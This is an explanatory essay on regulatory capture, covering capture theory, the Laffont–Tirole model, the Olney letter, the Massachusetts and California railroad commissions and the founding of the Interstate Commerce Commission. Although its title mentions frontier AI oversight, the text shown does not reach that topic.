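# How railroads, telephone companies and utilities captured their regulators, and what this means for frontier AI oversight

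## What is regulatory capture, and how is it recognised?

Regulatory capture occurs when firms steer their regulator, or the law behind it, towards serving the industry instead of the public interest. Governments create regulators to correct market failures, such as monopoly prices, pollution or dangerous products.

Woodrow Wilson remarked on regulatory capture in 1911, according to *The Concept of Regulatory Capture* (2014), by the American judge Richard Posner. Political scientists built a theory of it in the 1950s, and economists recast that theory in the 1970s. According to *What Is Regulatory Capture?*, by the political scientist Philip Wallach, the economists' version helped persuade American politicians of both parties to deregulate airlines, trucking and long-distance telephone calls. More recently, critics blamed capture for too little regulation after the financial crisis of 2007–2009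 and the Gulf of Mexico oil spill of 2010. The term needs a careful definition because people use it to criticise both too much regulation and too little.

Carpenter and Moss, a political scientist and a historian of economic policy, give the most careful definition in *Preventing Regulatory Capture* (2014). They define capture as the result or process by which an industry, through its own intent and action, repeatedly turns regulation away from the public interest and toward its own. "Repeatedly" excludes a single bad decision, and "intent and action" excludes cases where an industry benefits by luck, either because officials blundered or because a rule that serves the public also happens to suit the industry. Carpenter and Moss allow that a labour union or a campaign group could also capture a regulator, but they treat industry as the usual case.

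### Kinds of capture

Capture comes in degrees. Under weak capture, special interests reduce the value of regulation, but the public is still better off than it would be with no regulation. Under strong capture, the public would be better off with no regulation, or with a wholly new agency and policy. Suppose a rule would be worth $100 million a year to the public without industry interference. If industry pressure cuts that to $60 million, the capture is weak. If the rule instead costs the public a net $10 million a year, the capture is strong. Because the distinction depends on the harm done, capture counts as weak if the public still comes out ahead, even when officials act entirely for the industry's sake. Carpenter and Moss suspect that weak capture is fairly common and that strong capture is much rarer than the economists of the 1970s supposed.

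Capture can also make regulation either stricter or weaker. In entry-barrier capture, established firms use rules to keep competitors out, for example by welcoming a licence requirement that newcomers cannot meet. Corrosive capture weakens rules or their enforcement, so that firms save money on compliance. The early theorists worried almost entirely about entry barriers, while most accusations since the 1990s or so have concerned corrosion. Abolishing a licence requirement may remove an entry barrier, but abolishing a safety rule that an industry has already weakened would remove whatever protection is left. For strong corrosive capture, Carpenter and Moss suggest replacing the whole framework with a stricter one.

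An industry can get its way through the agency that regulates it or through the legislature that writes the law. Posner reserves the word "capture" for the first case, in which firms subvert the agency and bring it under their control. If the legislature wrote the law to shield the firms from competition, an agency that shields them is doing its job and has not been captured. Carpenter and Moss use the word more broadly, for law as well as for its application. The disagreement is partly about terminology, but it matters for reform. New commissioners or stricter ethics rules may rescue an agency that has drifted from its statute, but they will do little where the statute itself favours the industry.

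### Economic regulation and safety regulation

Economic regulation controls prices, profits and entry into a market. Safety regulation uses rules, inspection and enforcement to prevent injury, death and other physical harm. A 1977 article in the archive of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, makes a similar distinction between economic and "social" regulation. In its account, economic regulation usually governs the rates and services of a single industry, such as airlines. Social regulation specifies what a product must be like and the conditions in which it is made, often across many industries. For example, it may require toys to meet a specification or factories to be free of dust.

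Most of the classic studies of capture concern economic regulation, partly because American regulation dealt with economic concerns before humanitarian ones, as American Heritage's *The Regulatory Agencies* observes. The theorists of the 1950s and 1970s therefore had railroad, trucking, airline and broadcasting regulators to study, which set prices or decided who could enter a trade. Such an agency can organise something close to a cartel, whereas a safety inspectorate mostly imposes costs, and the usual dispute is over how strict it should be. Wallach reports that Posner thinks the subject of regulation has changed so completely that he wonders whether writers should retire the term "capture".

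The two kinds overlap. A safety rule can protect the public and still favour large firms, because they can bear the cost of compliance more easily. The economist Sam Peltzman, as described in Conversable Economist's *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation* (2022), points to the American requirement that companies prove new drugs safe and effective, which established manufacturers can afford far more easily than small innovators. This harms competition, but under the definition above it is capture only if the large firms pushed for the requirement, or for its particular form, against the public interest.

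### Why a regulator might drift

The political scientist Marver Bernstein offered an early explanation in *Regulating Business by Independent Commission* (1955), proposing that commissions have a life cycle of four phases: gestation, youth, a maturity in which they lose their vitality, and an old age of decline. This implies that a young commission's vigour is poor evidence of how it will behave later. Posner objects that the metaphor is misleading because ageing, unlike capture, does not require an attacker, and Bernstein actually described industries taking over commissions. A regulator may also weaken because a legislature underfunds it or the public loses interest, but this is capture only if the industry brought it about.

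In 1971 George Stigler argued in *The theory of economic regulation* that, as a rule, an industry acquires its regulation, which then operates "primarily for its benefit". He started from the state's power to coerce, which no firm has. An industry can use that power to obtain a subsidy, keep out new rivals, hold back substitute products or fix prices. Stigler expected most industries to prefer keeping out rivals to receiving a cash subsidy, because newcomers would soon arrive to share the cash.

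Stigler argued that a democracy grants such favours, even though the losers far outnumber the winners, because each loser has too little at stake to fight them. He estimated that American quotas on imported oil cost at least $5 billion a year, or about $25 for each of roughly 200 million Americans. That was too little to make studying oil policy worthwhile for anyone, let alone organising against it. The refiners had billions at stake between them and every reason to organise. Elections do not correct this imbalance, because voters choose a representative for a whole set of policies and cannot vote on oil quotas alone. A politician who refuses favours to ten industries gains ten determined opponents and little thanks from the public, which barely notices.

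Stigler's own evidence was mixed. He examined the weight limits that American states had placed on trucks by the early 1930s. He expected railroads to press for tight limits where trucks competed with them most, which was on short hauls. Limits were tighter in states with shorter rail hauls, and looser where farmers owned many trucks or the roads were good. Those three factors accounted for about half of the variation among states in the limits for four-wheel trucks and about a quarter for six-wheel trucks. The evidence was clearer in Texas and Louisiana, which allowed a payload of 14,000 pounds on trucks that served a single railroad station, but only 7,000 pounds on trucks that served two or more and so competed with the railroad. His second study, on the dates at which states began to license eleven occupations, produced weaker evidence. More than half of the estimated effects were statistically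 insignificant, and Stigler conceded that the results were not robust.

Later economists softened the theory. In Peltzman's 1976 version, officials balance the interests of several groups, so business does not always win. ProMarket's *George Stigler 50 Years Later* (2022) credits Stigler with opening regulation to political analysis, but rejects the inference that regulation always does more harm than the problem it is meant to fix. His argument from concentrated gains and scattered losses has held up better than the sweeping rule he drew from it. The argument applies to safety as readily as to prices. Stricter inspections immediately raise costs for a few firms, while slightly lowering the risk of an accident for many people, who will never know whether the inspections protected them.

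In Stigler's account, officials respond to votes and money, but other writers have described forms of capture that need neither. *Administrative Law, Filter Failure, and Information Capture*, by the law professor Wendy Wagner (2010), studies how the US Environmental Protection Agency writes rules on pollution and toxic substances. American law requires an agency to consider all the comments it receives, and doesn't limit their length or complexity. A well-funded company can therefore continuously send letters, technical studies, meeting requests and petitions, and threaten to sue over any point the agency neglects. Public interest groups cannot afford to read it all. As the issues grow more technical, these groups also find it harder to explain to donors why the rule matters, and some drop out halfway. This leaves the agency hearing from one side and compiling a lopsided record, which a court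 may later review.

Wagner calls this information capture, a term that also covers the simpler case of a regulator that depends on the firms it regulates for facts it cannot gather itself. The kind Wagner describes affects even honest officials who are determined to resist it, and it can happen when no company is trying to manipulate the regulator, because the law rewards everyone for sending too much information. Her evidence comes from health and environmental rules, so it is closer to safety regulation than Stigler's evidence on trucks and oil quotas.

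The legal scholar James Kwak describes cultural capture, in which regulators come to see problems as the industry sees them, without bribes or threats. Wallach summarises Kwak's three mechanisms. Regulators may identify with the people they regulate, sometimes because staff move back and forth between regulator and industry (the "revolving door"). They may defer to high-status executives. And they may go easy on people they meet face to face, out of empathy or a wish to avoid conflict. Engstrom (2013) contrasts this gradual "colonization of ideas" with the classic account, in which capture results from unequal stakes. Carpenter and Moss suspect that cultural capture is better suited to weakening regulation (corrosive capture) than to creating rules that keep competitors out (entry-barrier capture). A whole industry can agree that regulation is too heavy, whereas a new barrier to entry divides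 the firms it protects from the firms it shuts out.

Cultural capture is the hardest kind to prove. An official who shares the industry's view may have absorbed it by socialising with people in the industry, or may have examined the evidence and found that the industry was right. Kwak himself concedes, in Wallach's summary, that it is hard to show that the financial deregulation before 2008 clearly went against the public interest, given what people could have known at the time.

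### The price of an official's silence

The economists Jean-Jacques Laffont and Jean Tirole modelled part of this mathematically in *The Politics of Government Decision-Making* (1991). In their model, a monopoly firm knows whether its costs are low or high. Congress does not know, and relies on an agency to find out. The agency's investigation sometimes yields proof and sometimes yields nothing. An official who has proof can pass it on or pretend to have found nothing, but cannot forge it.

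A firm gains from keeping Congress ignorant of its costs only if those costs are low. When Congress doesn't know the firm's costs, it has to offer terms on which even a high-cost firm could survive, and a low-cost firm keeps the difference, S. Proof that costs are low would eliminate S, so the firm has a reason to suppress it. The firm has no reason to suppress proof that costs are high, because it would lose nothing.

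To keep the official silent, the firm must offer some favour. *The Politics of Government Decision-Making* (Laffont and Tirole, 1988 working paper) lists the forms this takes: bribes, which are rare, hopes of a later job, friendly personal relations, restraint in criticising the agency in public, and help for elected officials who have influence over the agency. A job may work better than cash, according to *A Dynamic Theory of Regulatory Capture* (De Chiara and Schwarz, 2023), because visible hiring shows that the firm is ready to reward leniency, which a secret payment cannot do.

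Favours are wasteful. A dinner costs the company more than it is worth to the guest, and an illegal payment carries the risk of prosecution. Let k be the share of the firm's outlay that reaches the official as a benefit. The firm will spend at most S, so the most that the official can gain from silence is k times S. The official therefore reports the damaging finding only if the reward for reporting, R, is at least that large:

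R ≥ k × S

In the original notation, each dollar of benefit to the official costs the firm 1 + λ dollars, and k equals 1/(1 + λ). In a hypothetical case, the firm gains $500 million from the official's silence, but only two cents of each dollar it spends reach the official, so k = 0.02. To meet the condition, the reward for reporting must be at least $10 million, so even very inefficient favours can tempt an official when the firm has enough to gain.

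| Situation | Firm's gain from silence (S) | Share reaching the official (k) | Smallest sufficient reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | $500 million | 0.02 | $10 million |
| Lower stakes | $100 million | 0.02 | $2 million |
| Favours harder to deliver | $500 million | 0.005 | $2.5 million |
| Both changes | $100 million | 0.005 | $0.5 million |

A government can lower S, so that less depends on a single official's report. It can lower k, for example by restricting the jobs that officials may take after they leave, or by raising the penalties for gifts. Or it can raise R, which in the model is extra income, though Congress can also use penalties such as budget cuts and embarrassing investigations. No government pays an inspector $10 million for an honest report, which is a reason to expect lowering S and k to prevent more capture than raising R.

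Laffont and Tirole found that Congress should always guard against capture partly by reducing what a firm can gain from it. Congress does this by giving a firm that appears to have high costs a contract closer to one that simply reimburses its spending. A low-cost firm then gains less by posing as a high-cost one, but a firm under such a contract works less hard to cut costs, and consumers pay a higher price. The threat of capture therefore makes regulation worse even though the regulator and the firm exchange no favours, and an investigator who looked only for bribes would miss the harm.

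In the model, some groups also struggle to influence an agency however well they organise. An official's power is the ability to hide information, so consumers who want the truth reported have no reason to pay for it, while those who gain from concealment do. Money on the public's side does not simply cancel money on the industry's side, and two groups that both prefer a badly informed Congress can make matters worse together. In one version, local residents who want a polluting factory to produce less share the owner's interest in keeping Congress uninformed.

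All of this concerns prices and costs, but the inequality extends easily to safety if S is the money a firm saves by avoiding a recall or shutdown when an inspector's bad finding stays hidden. Two of the model's assumptions carry over less easily. The first is that evidence is hard, meaning that no one can dispute it once an official releases it. Many safety findings are judgments about risk, which a firm can dispute and an official can shade without hiding anything. The second is that Congress faithfully serves the public, which Laffont and Tirole call an oversimplification because legislators face pressure from the same interests.

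### How to test a claim of capture

Motives and mechanisms are easy to find, and for that reason they prove little. Carpenter and Moss compare the usual standard of argument to convicting a son of murder because neighbours heard him quarrel with his father. They ask anyone who alleges capture to do three things:

- State what the public interest required, in a form that evidence or argument could show to be wrong.
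- Show that policy shifted away from that and toward the industry's interest.
- Show that the industry intended the shift and acted to bring it about, effectively enough to have plausibly caused an appreciable part of it.

The test rules out Stigler's advice to infer a regulation's true purpose from who actually gained by it. The economist Roger Noll pointed out that every regulation moves income from some people to others, so a search for winners always succeeds. For example, in 1992 the economist W. Kip Viscusi noted that large textile firms, having paid to meet an American safety limit on cotton dust in factories, no longer pressed for changes to it. He presumed that they valued the rule as a barrier to newcomers. Carpenter and Moss reply that a rule may also survive because of inertia, the many vetoes in American lawmaking, or public support.

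Closer study has overturned some well-known diagnoses of capture. In 1927 the Federal Radio Commission declined to open more of the radio spectrum to broadcasting, and later economists presented this as established stations shutting out competitors. Wallach describes how Moss and Jonathan Decker re-examined the record and found that radio engineers, set manufacturers and amateurs had all opposed expansion, each for their own reasons. The broadcasters were split, and some were among expansion's strongest supporters. The policy may have suited some stations, but the case does not meet the third part of the test.

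Elections can also make a regulator look captured. The political scientists Sanford Gordon and Catherine Hafer studied American mine safety, where enforcement tightens after a disaster and later relaxes. Critics attribute the relaxation to capture. Gordon and Hafer suggest instead that inspectors go easier on mines when voters have elected a government friendly to business. If so, miners may be no safer, but the remedy would have to come from voters rather than from the inspectorate.

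The test's designers admit that it will miss some real cases, because industries seldom write down an intention to subvert the public interest, and outsiders seldom see the documents when they do. The Civil Aeronautics Board, which controlled airline routes and fares, comes closest to passing. It did not admit a single new trunk airline between its creation in 1938 and Stigler's article, but Carpenter and Moss judge the proof of the industry's part incomplete even here. Wallach adds that the first requirement is harder to meet than it looks, because people disagree about what the public interest is. One chapter of the same volume infers capture from business's consistent success in shaping transport rules, without saying what the rules should have been. That kind of evidence cannot show whether an agency was captured or was persuaded by a good argument.

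The requirement of intent also fits poorly with Wagner's findings. If a flood of technical comments skews a rule and no company meant it to, the public is no better off than if one had, yet the episode doesn't meet the definition. It makes sense to judge the industry's blame separately from the danger to the regulator. Blame depends on what the industry intended, but the danger depends on where the regulator gets its information and who else takes part in its decisions, so a government can address it without proving bad faith.

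### The Olney letter

The most famous document in the literature on regulatory capture is an 1892 letter from Richard Olney, a corporate lawyer who soon became US attorney general, to Charles E. Perkins, the president of a railroad. Perkins was considering whether to seek the repeal of the Interstate Commerce Act, the 1887 law that created the Interstate Commerce Commission to regulate railroads. Olney advised him to use the commission rather than destroy it. He wrote that the courts had already limited its functions and that it could be very useful to the railroads. In his view, it satisfied the popular demand for government supervision while that supervision was "almost entirely nominal". He expected the commission to lean further toward "the business and railroad view of things" as it aged, and to help protect the railroads from hostile legislation.

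The letter anticipates much of the later theory, including Bernstein's ageing commission and something close to Kwak's cultural capture. It also identifies a benefit missing from Stigler's list, the political cover that a weak regulator gives to the industry it supervises. Carpenter and Moss name the letter among the core evidence on which Bernstein and other founders of the theory relied, so its agreement with his life cycle is not independent support for it.

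The letter provides little of the evidence that the three requirements call for. It contains no standard for what railroad regulation should have achieved. It also reports no shift in the commission's decisions toward the railroads. Olney attributed the commission's weakness in 1892 to the courts, and he expected its sympathy for the railroads to come later. The letter is better evidence of intent, because it shows a well-placed adviser urging a railroad president to make use of the regulator. But it does not show that Perkins or anyone else followed the advice, or that the commission yielded. Carpenter and Moss conclude that it reveals only what one potentially interested observer predicted. Testing that prediction requires evidence of the commission's later decisions and of what the railroads did to obtain them.

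## Did railroads control the state railroad commissions?

Olney was writing about a federal commission only five years old. Several states had regulated railroads for longer, and Massachusetts and California had chosen nearly opposite designs. Massachusetts created a board in 1869 that could investigate and publish but could compel very little. California created a commission in its 1879 constitution and gave it power to set railroad rates. The evidence that railroads controlled the commission is much stronger for California, where the commission had far more power.

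### Publicity in Massachusetts

*Ten Years' Working of the Massachusetts Railroad Commission* (Crafts, 1883), an admiring history, describes how the commission worked. The governor appointed three commissioners for staggered three-year terms, and nobody who worked for a railroad in the state or owned its stock could serve. The commission could demand information from any company, including its contracts and rates, and had to investigate every fatal accident. If it thought a company should repair its track, improve a station or lower a fare, it advised the company by letter and described the case in its annual report to the legislature. If a company kept breaking the law, the commission could refer it to the attorney general.

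Charles Francis Adams Jr., a lawyer and one of the first three members, directed the board's work for a decade. He had already published an exposé of the fight for control of the Erie Railroad and lobbied for an expert, apolitical commission, according to the biographical entry *Adams Jr., Charles Francis (1835-1915)*. In *The Railroad Problem* (1878), Adams compared the board to a lens that focuses scattered rays of public opinion on one point. The board could only persuade, so the commissioners had to study each question and argue it openly, sometimes on the railroad's side. Adams came to believe the board was stronger without the power to give orders.

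Railroad managers were unimpressed by the board at first. When it suggested in 1871 that companies review their rates, one general manager replied that he did not suppose it seriously meant to advise experienced railroad men on their duties. The board opposed fixing rates by law, because the lines differed too much for any general rule. It made recommendations on individual complaints instead, and Crafts claims that companies promptly followed nearly all of them. From 1871 the board also urged the state to buy the Fitchburg Railroad and run it as a cheaper competitor. The legislature refused, but a board controlled by the railroads would hardly have proposed it. In 1876 the legislature let the board prescribe the railroads' accounting methods and supervise their books, which made it less dependent on the figures the companies chose to supply.

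The board used the same method for safety. In August 1871 an express train on the Eastern Railroad ran into the back of a local train at Revere, near Boston, and killed about 30 people. The railroad barely used the telegraph, the local train had only dim hand lanterns at its rear, and the express lacked the Westinghouse air brake, which railroads elsewhere already used widely. The commissioners investigated and agreed with managers of the main lines on a better code of operating rules. They also pressed for air brakes, stronger cars and the block system of signals, which allows only one train at a time on each stretch of track.

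In *Novel Appliances*, a chapter of his 1879 book on railroad accidents, Adams describes company presidents indignantly insisting that their old hand brakes were better than the Westinghouse brake. The companies still gave way, and a year after the Revere collision, Massachusetts railroads had fitted train brakes to 93 locomotives and 415 cars. Two years later the totals were 313 and 997, and in 1877 the board reported that the brake was in general use. The Miller platform, a way of building and coupling cars to keep them from crushing into one another, was on 778 of 1,548 cars in 1873 and 1,685 of 1,792 in 1878. In the seven years after the collision, the state's railroads carried about 230 million passengers, and only two died from causes beyond their own control.

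Adams was praising his own board, and the companies faced other pressures besides publicity. Crafts notes that managers also learned from the Revere accident how much money a company could lose in damages. Neither writer compares Massachusetts with a similar state that had no such board, so it is hard to say how much of the improvement the commissioners caused.

A later disaster showed the limits of the board's advice. In December 1881 the board suggested that the Boston & Providence Railroad test an oddly built bridge in West Roxbury under a heavy load, and repeat the test at intervals. The company tested it once and sent the board no record of the result. In 1881 and again in 1882, the board also told the company to lay the ties on its bridges closer together and fit guard rails, but the company did neither on the West Roxbury bridge. On 14 March 1887 two iron hangers supporting the bridge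 floor broke under a morning train, and the bridge collapsed, killing 23 people and injuring more than 100.

The Massachusetts Board of Railroad Commissioners' *Special Report in Relation to the Disaster on Monday, March 14, 1887* blamed the railroad for the bridge collapse. The railroad's only bridge inspector had trained as a machinist and had never realised that the hangers mattered. The commissioners admitted that their own inspections could only be "cursory", because the state had more than a thousand bridges and they had no full-time bridge expert. They asked for a law requiring a qualified engineer to examine each railroad bridge at least once every two years and report to the board. This suggests a regulator with too little staff and authority, which is a different failing from capture.

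Other states had already given their commissioners stronger safety powers. By 1883, commissioners in Maine, Michigan and Missouri could stop trains from running over dangerous track, according to the summary of state laws published with Crafts's history. In Missouri, if a company ignored a safety order and someone died as a result, its superintendent and the train's engineer and conductor faced two to ten years in prison. The summary does not record how often anyone used these powers.

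Adams left the board in 1879 and was president of the Union Pacific Railroad from 1884 to 1890. While a director of that company, he told the Massachusetts congressman John D. Long that everything in a railroad bill depended on the commissioners who carried it out. Technology Liberation Front's *big business vs regulation* (2008) quotes him: "In the hands of the right men, any bill would produce the desired results." The post cites this as evidence that railroads wanted regulation they could steer. It may be, but Adams had argued for years that commissions depend on the quality of their members. His Union Pacific presidency is also weak evidence that he had favoured Massachusetts railroads, since it began five years after he left the board and the company's lines were far to the west.

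Crafts's account gives a better reason to suspect that the Massachusetts board suited the railroads. Crafts writes that the more prudent managers accepted the bill of 1869 because they feared a harsher one, and that the board later protected them from unwise legislation and from an "exacting or indignant public". Olney saw much the same political value in the federal commission. But a regulator can be useful to an industry without being captured by it, and the board also published criticism that cost the companies money.

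### The Granger commissions

In the Midwest, pressure on regulators came mainly from the railroads' customers. Railroads competed fiercely for traffic between large towns but charged high rates where they had no rival, so a farmer might pay more to send goods 20 miles than 40. Farmers in the Grange movement won laws in the early 1870s to restrain the railroads, and states set up commissions to enforce them. Adams wrote that these commissioners' job was to prosecute, and that people judged them by how hostile they were to the companies. Many railroad officials announced that they would ignore the new laws.

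Adams thought the companies had been foolish, because ordinary courtesy would probably have won over commissioners who knew little about railroads. Illinois had three entirely different sets of commissioners between 1871 and 1877, and some of the ablest men on the Granger commissions soon left to work for railroads. After the Supreme Court upheld the states' authority, the companies became "at once compliant and formidable", and their money and expertise began to have an effect. Adams was promoting a rival design, which is a reason to give his low opinion of the Granger commissioners less weight. Still, the commissions' early hostility was weak evidence of how they would behave later.

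### California's elected commission

California created its first railroad commission in 1876, with authority to supervise both charges and safety. The railroads refused to file the reports the law required, and the commissioners could not force them to. Two years later the legislature replaced the commissioners with a single official, who mostly gathered statistics. The dominant company was the Central Pacific, whose owners also controlled the Southern Pacific. Daggett (1922), in *Chapters on the History of the Southern Pacific*, describes what happened next in detail.

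After a drought, high unemployment and riots, delegates wrote a much stronger commission into the constitution of 1879. Each of three districts would elect one commissioner for a four-year term. The commission could set passenger and freight rates, examine the companies' books and prescribe their accounts. Courts had to treat its rates as "conclusively just and reasonable", and a company that charged more faced a fine of up to $20,000 for each offence. Opponents warned that three men could move railroad stock prices at will. Supporters replied that someone had to control rates, and that the legislature was slow, inexpert and open to corruption.

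One of the first three commissioners, Joseph Cone, was a rich rancher and an old acquaintance of Leland Stanford, a co-owner of the railroad. The second, George Stoneman, was a Democratic politician known for defending the public, and later became governor. The third, C. J. Beerstecher, was a San Francisco lawyer whose practice brought in perhaps $50 a month. Beerstecher came from the "sand-lot" movement of discontented workers, so Stoneman expected his support, but Beerstecher usually voted with Cone.

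None of the three commissioners treated the job as full-time work. Cone and Stoneman each worked about five or six days a month, and Beerstecher spent about two hours a day at the office. They began by adopting the companies' existing rates and accounting methods. Stoneman tried to examine the railroad's books but found them "all Greek", and he had no authority to hire an expert. Beerstecher later testified that he had not considered it his business to pry into the companies' affairs.

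The commission's record on rates was meagre:

- In May 1880 Stoneman proposed maximum freight rates of five or six cents per ton-mile, depending on distance, along with limits on passenger fares. The other two voted him down.
- In February 1881 the commission adopted a schedule of lower passenger fares, and a freight schedule by Cone that mainly cut rates on farm products from northern California.
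- Cone then took the figures to the Southern Pacific's offices, where managers objected that the cuts would damage the company's credit. The company agreed not to fight the freight cuts, and Cone agreed not to press the passenger cuts until at least October. Daggett found no evidence that the commission had authorised him to bargain.
- In September 1882 Cone and Stoneman set a maximum fare of four cents a mile. The commission suspended it in October so that the companies could be heard, and Stoneman resigned before the next meeting.

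The commission's only lasting achievement in two years and seven months was a cut in farm rates, which the railroad had conceded to a commissioner who was himself a farmer.

Meanwhile, two of the commissioners had prospered. Beerstecher ended his term at least $12,000 richer. He claimed to have saved his entire salary of $4,000 a year by living on his legal practice, but court records and the commission's bailiff contradicted this. Daggett calls the evidence that the railroad bribed him circumstantial but convincing.

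Cone's case involves two land deals. In April 1880 he asked the Central Pacific to reserve about 34,000 acres of grazing land for him, then rejected the price and left the land office angry. When a settler named Wilson applied to buy part of the tract, the company's land agent refused to sell. The agent later explained that the commissioners had broader powers than the Czar of Russia and he could not risk adding to the quarrel. Cone eventually bought the whole tract for $29,199.67, or about 86 cents an acre.

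In the second deal, Cone bought a ranch in April 1881 and sold it that September to the treasurer of the Southern Pacific at a profit of about $100,000, or 25 years of a commissioner's salary, although he called it the worst trade he had ever made. A legislative committee later cleared Stoneman. It found that Cone had sacrificed the state's interests out of friendship for Stanford and received favours in return, and that only bribery could explain Beerstecher's conduct. Daggett agrees with both findings.

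This case comes close to meeting Carpenter's test for capture. The constitution supplied a standard of the public interest, since it prohibited discrimination between customers and required the commission to set rates and prescribe accounts. Cone and Beerstecher repeatedly fell short of that standard in ways that helped the railroad, and the committee found that they had knowingly permitted discrimination. Their rate decisions are harder to prove wrong, because nobody had established what a fair rate would be.

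There is also good evidence of the railroad's intent. In the 1870s Collis Huntington, another of its owners, praised a colleague for "looking after" the state's earlier railroad commissioners, and suggested taking them on a trip along the line while receipts were poor. Issel and Cherny, in *Politics of Business*, quote his view that if a company had to pay to have the right thing done, paying was "only just and fair". Some doubt remains about why the commission was accommodating. Cone was Stanford's friend before he took office and might have been just as accommodating without the land, and the commission had too little money to do its job properly. On Carpenter and Moss's scale this was probably weak capture, because shippers still got some lower rates and nothing suggests that they would have been better off with no commission.

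### The 1895 rate order and the 1911 reform

It is less clear how far the railroad controlled the commissions that followed. J. M. Bassett, once Stanford's secretary and later a relentless critic of the company, wrote in 1895 that it had owned at least two members of every commission before the latest election. Daggett considers Bassett a partisan, but notes that prominent Californians had made similar accusations for decades with little contradiction.

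That election brought in two commissioners, Hugh La Rue and James Stanton, who had pledged to cut the Southern Pacific's freight rates by an average of 25 percent. In September 1895 the commission unanimously ordered an 8 percent cut in grain rates, and La Rue and Stanton outvoted their colleague to approve the general reduction. The company went to federal court, where it claimed the cuts would cost it $1.6 million a year and leave it unable to pay to run its trains safely. The United States government intervened on the company's side.

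In *Southern Pac. Co. v. Board of Railroad Com'rs of California* (1896), Judge Joseph McKenna ruled that courts could block unreasonably low rates, and he struck down the clause that made the commission's rates conclusive under the Fourteenth Amendment. The 25 percent resolution was not yet a schedule that a court could review, but he restrained the grain cut because he found that the company's finances could not support a reduction. He did not hold the election pledge against the commissioners, or the fact that La Rue shipped farm produce himself. The railroad evidently did not control this commission, and defeated it by lawful means. It would be hard to distinguish this episode from the capture of the early 1880s by looking only at the rates.

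Hiram Johnson won the governorship in 1910 on a promise to drive the Southern Pacific out of California politics. In 1911 voters replaced the three elected commissioners with five appointed by the governor, and the legislature also gave the commission authority over gas, electricity, water and telephone companies. (Its successor, the California Public Utilities Commission, oversaw the gas pipeline that exploded at San Bruno in 2010.) The reform changed the commission's membership, powers and political backing at once, so appointment alone cannot be assumed to explain any later improvement.

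### Power, publicity and election

| | Massachusetts, 1869 | California, 1879 |
|---|---|---|
| Selection | Appointed by the governor | Elected by district |
| Rates | Could recommend changes | Could set binding rates |
| Accounts | Could prescribe and supervise them from 1876 | Could prescribe them, but kept the companies' own |
| Safety | Investigated accidents and recommended repairs and equipment | Had no comparable role in Daggett's account |

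The California evidence therefore concerns economic regulation. Only the Massachusetts evidence is of much use on safety. The main weakness there was that a railroad could ignore the commission's good advice until people died.

California's railroad commissioners were worth corrupting because they had formal power. In Laffont and Tirole's model, the temptation grows with how much a firm can gain from an official's silence. The Southern Pacific put the cost of one set of rate cuts at $1.6 million a year, while each commissioner earned $4,000. A Massachusetts commissioner could offer a railroad much less, because he could not issue binding orders.

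Publicity made favours harder to hide. The Massachusetts board had to publish reasons for its decisions, whereas Cone settled passenger fares privately in the company's offices. But the bridge collapse showed that publicity could not replace inspectors. Californians could change their commission's direction by electing new commissioners, and they did so in 1894. Elections did not keep the first commissioners honest, however, and voters learned the details of Cone's land deals too late to prevent the harm.

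Two states are too few to settle which design is better. Crafts points out that Massachusetts had no giant railroad monopoly and had reserved the right to control its railroads when it chartered them. Both states also revised their original designs. In 1911, as California stopped electing its commissioners, Massachusetts strengthened its board's powers over rates and equipment, according to SNAC's *Massachusetts. Board of Railroad Commissioners*, an archival record. Neither state could do much about traffic that crossed its borders. The lawyer Louis Brandeis complained in *The New Haven* that Massachusetts had no effective legal control over the New Haven railroad "except in strictly local matters", because the Constitution left interstate commerce to Congress.

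## Was the Interstate Commerce Commission captured?

The evidence that the railroads captured the Interstate Commerce Commission is strong only for the later part of its history. Congress created the commission in 1887 to deal with traffic that crossed state borders, and it lasted 108 years. It was the leading example for early theorists of capture, but until the First World War the commission and the railroads were mostly opponents. By the 1930s, the commission was protecting the railroads from competition by trucks and barges.

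### Who wanted the act of 1887?

The Grangers complained that railroads charged more for some short trips than for longer ones, and the House debated this mainly in relation to the lines between Chicago and New York. Rival companies also formed pools to share traffic or revenue and keep prices up. In October 1886 the Supreme Court's *Wabash* decision reduced the states' power to regulate railroads engaged in interstate commerce. Congress would probably have acted even without that ruling, judging by the earlier debates that Poole and Rosenthal (1993) examined in *The Enduring Nineteenth-Century Battle for Economic Regulation*.

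The historian Gabriel Kolko argued in *Railroads and Regulation* (1965) that railroad executives themselves promoted federal regulation because they wanted stability and feared harsher measures from radicals. He took their failure to protest against regulation as a sign that they did not believe in free markets. Bradley's *Reconsidering Gabriel Kolko* disputes this inference because American railroads had never been ordinary private businesses. They owed their existence to state charters, many of which contained regulatory conditions, so an executive could accept some regulation without seeking protection from competitors. According to McCraw's literature review, *Regulation in America* (1975), the historian Lee Benson had concluded that railroad men supported regulation only reluctantly.

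On 30 July 1886 the House of Representatives chose between two bills. The bill from John Reagan, a Texas Democrat, banned pools, forbade higher charges for shorter hauls and left enforcement to the courts. Senator Shelby Cullom's bill relied on a commission, which the railroads preferred. Reagan's bill won by 134 votes to 104. The final act was a compromise that banned pools and restricted short-haul charges but also created the commission.

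The short-haul rule divided the railroads' customers. Suppose a railroad charges $10 for a shipment from Chicago to New York, where it has rivals, and $15 from a town halfway along the line. To comply, it can cut the town's price to $10, raise Chicago's to $15, or set both somewhere in between. The town's shippers may gain while Chicago's pay more. The railroad also has less reason to start a price war in Chicago, because it would have to offer the town the same low price.

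Gilligan, Marshall and Weingast (1989), in *Regulation and the theory of legislative choice*, argue that the winners were the groups best represented in Congress. Members of the relevant committees could veto other people's proposals, and a bill needed a majority in both chambers. Their earlier study of share prices, *The Economic Incidence of the Interstate Commerce Act of 1887* (1987), found that as the act neared passage, the shares of railroads and shipping firms moved in ways that fitted their analysis of the short-haul rule. The commission's early rulings then took away some of the railroads' unusual returns. They concluded that the act served several interests, not just one.

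Poole and Rosenthal doubted that local economic interests explained the votes so well. They placed each representative on two general scales, calculated from votes on all kinds of issues. One ran from left to right, and the other roughly separated farm from city. These positions correctly classified 92% of the votes in the contest between Reagan's bill and Cullom's, compared with 81% for economic measures such as local railroad capital and the value of farmland. Guessing that everyone voted with the majority would have been right 56% of the time. Members from the former Confederacy backed Reagan's bill by 57 to 4, while only about 5% of New England's voting members did.

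A politician's general outlook may reflect the economic interests of his region, so these results don't show that ideology mattered instead of money. But they make it hard to believe that the railroads wrote the law, since its firmest supporters were the members most hostile to large corporations. The railroads got a commission along with two restrictions they had opposed. That falls short of capture as Carpenter and Moss define it, which requires a shift away from the public interest.

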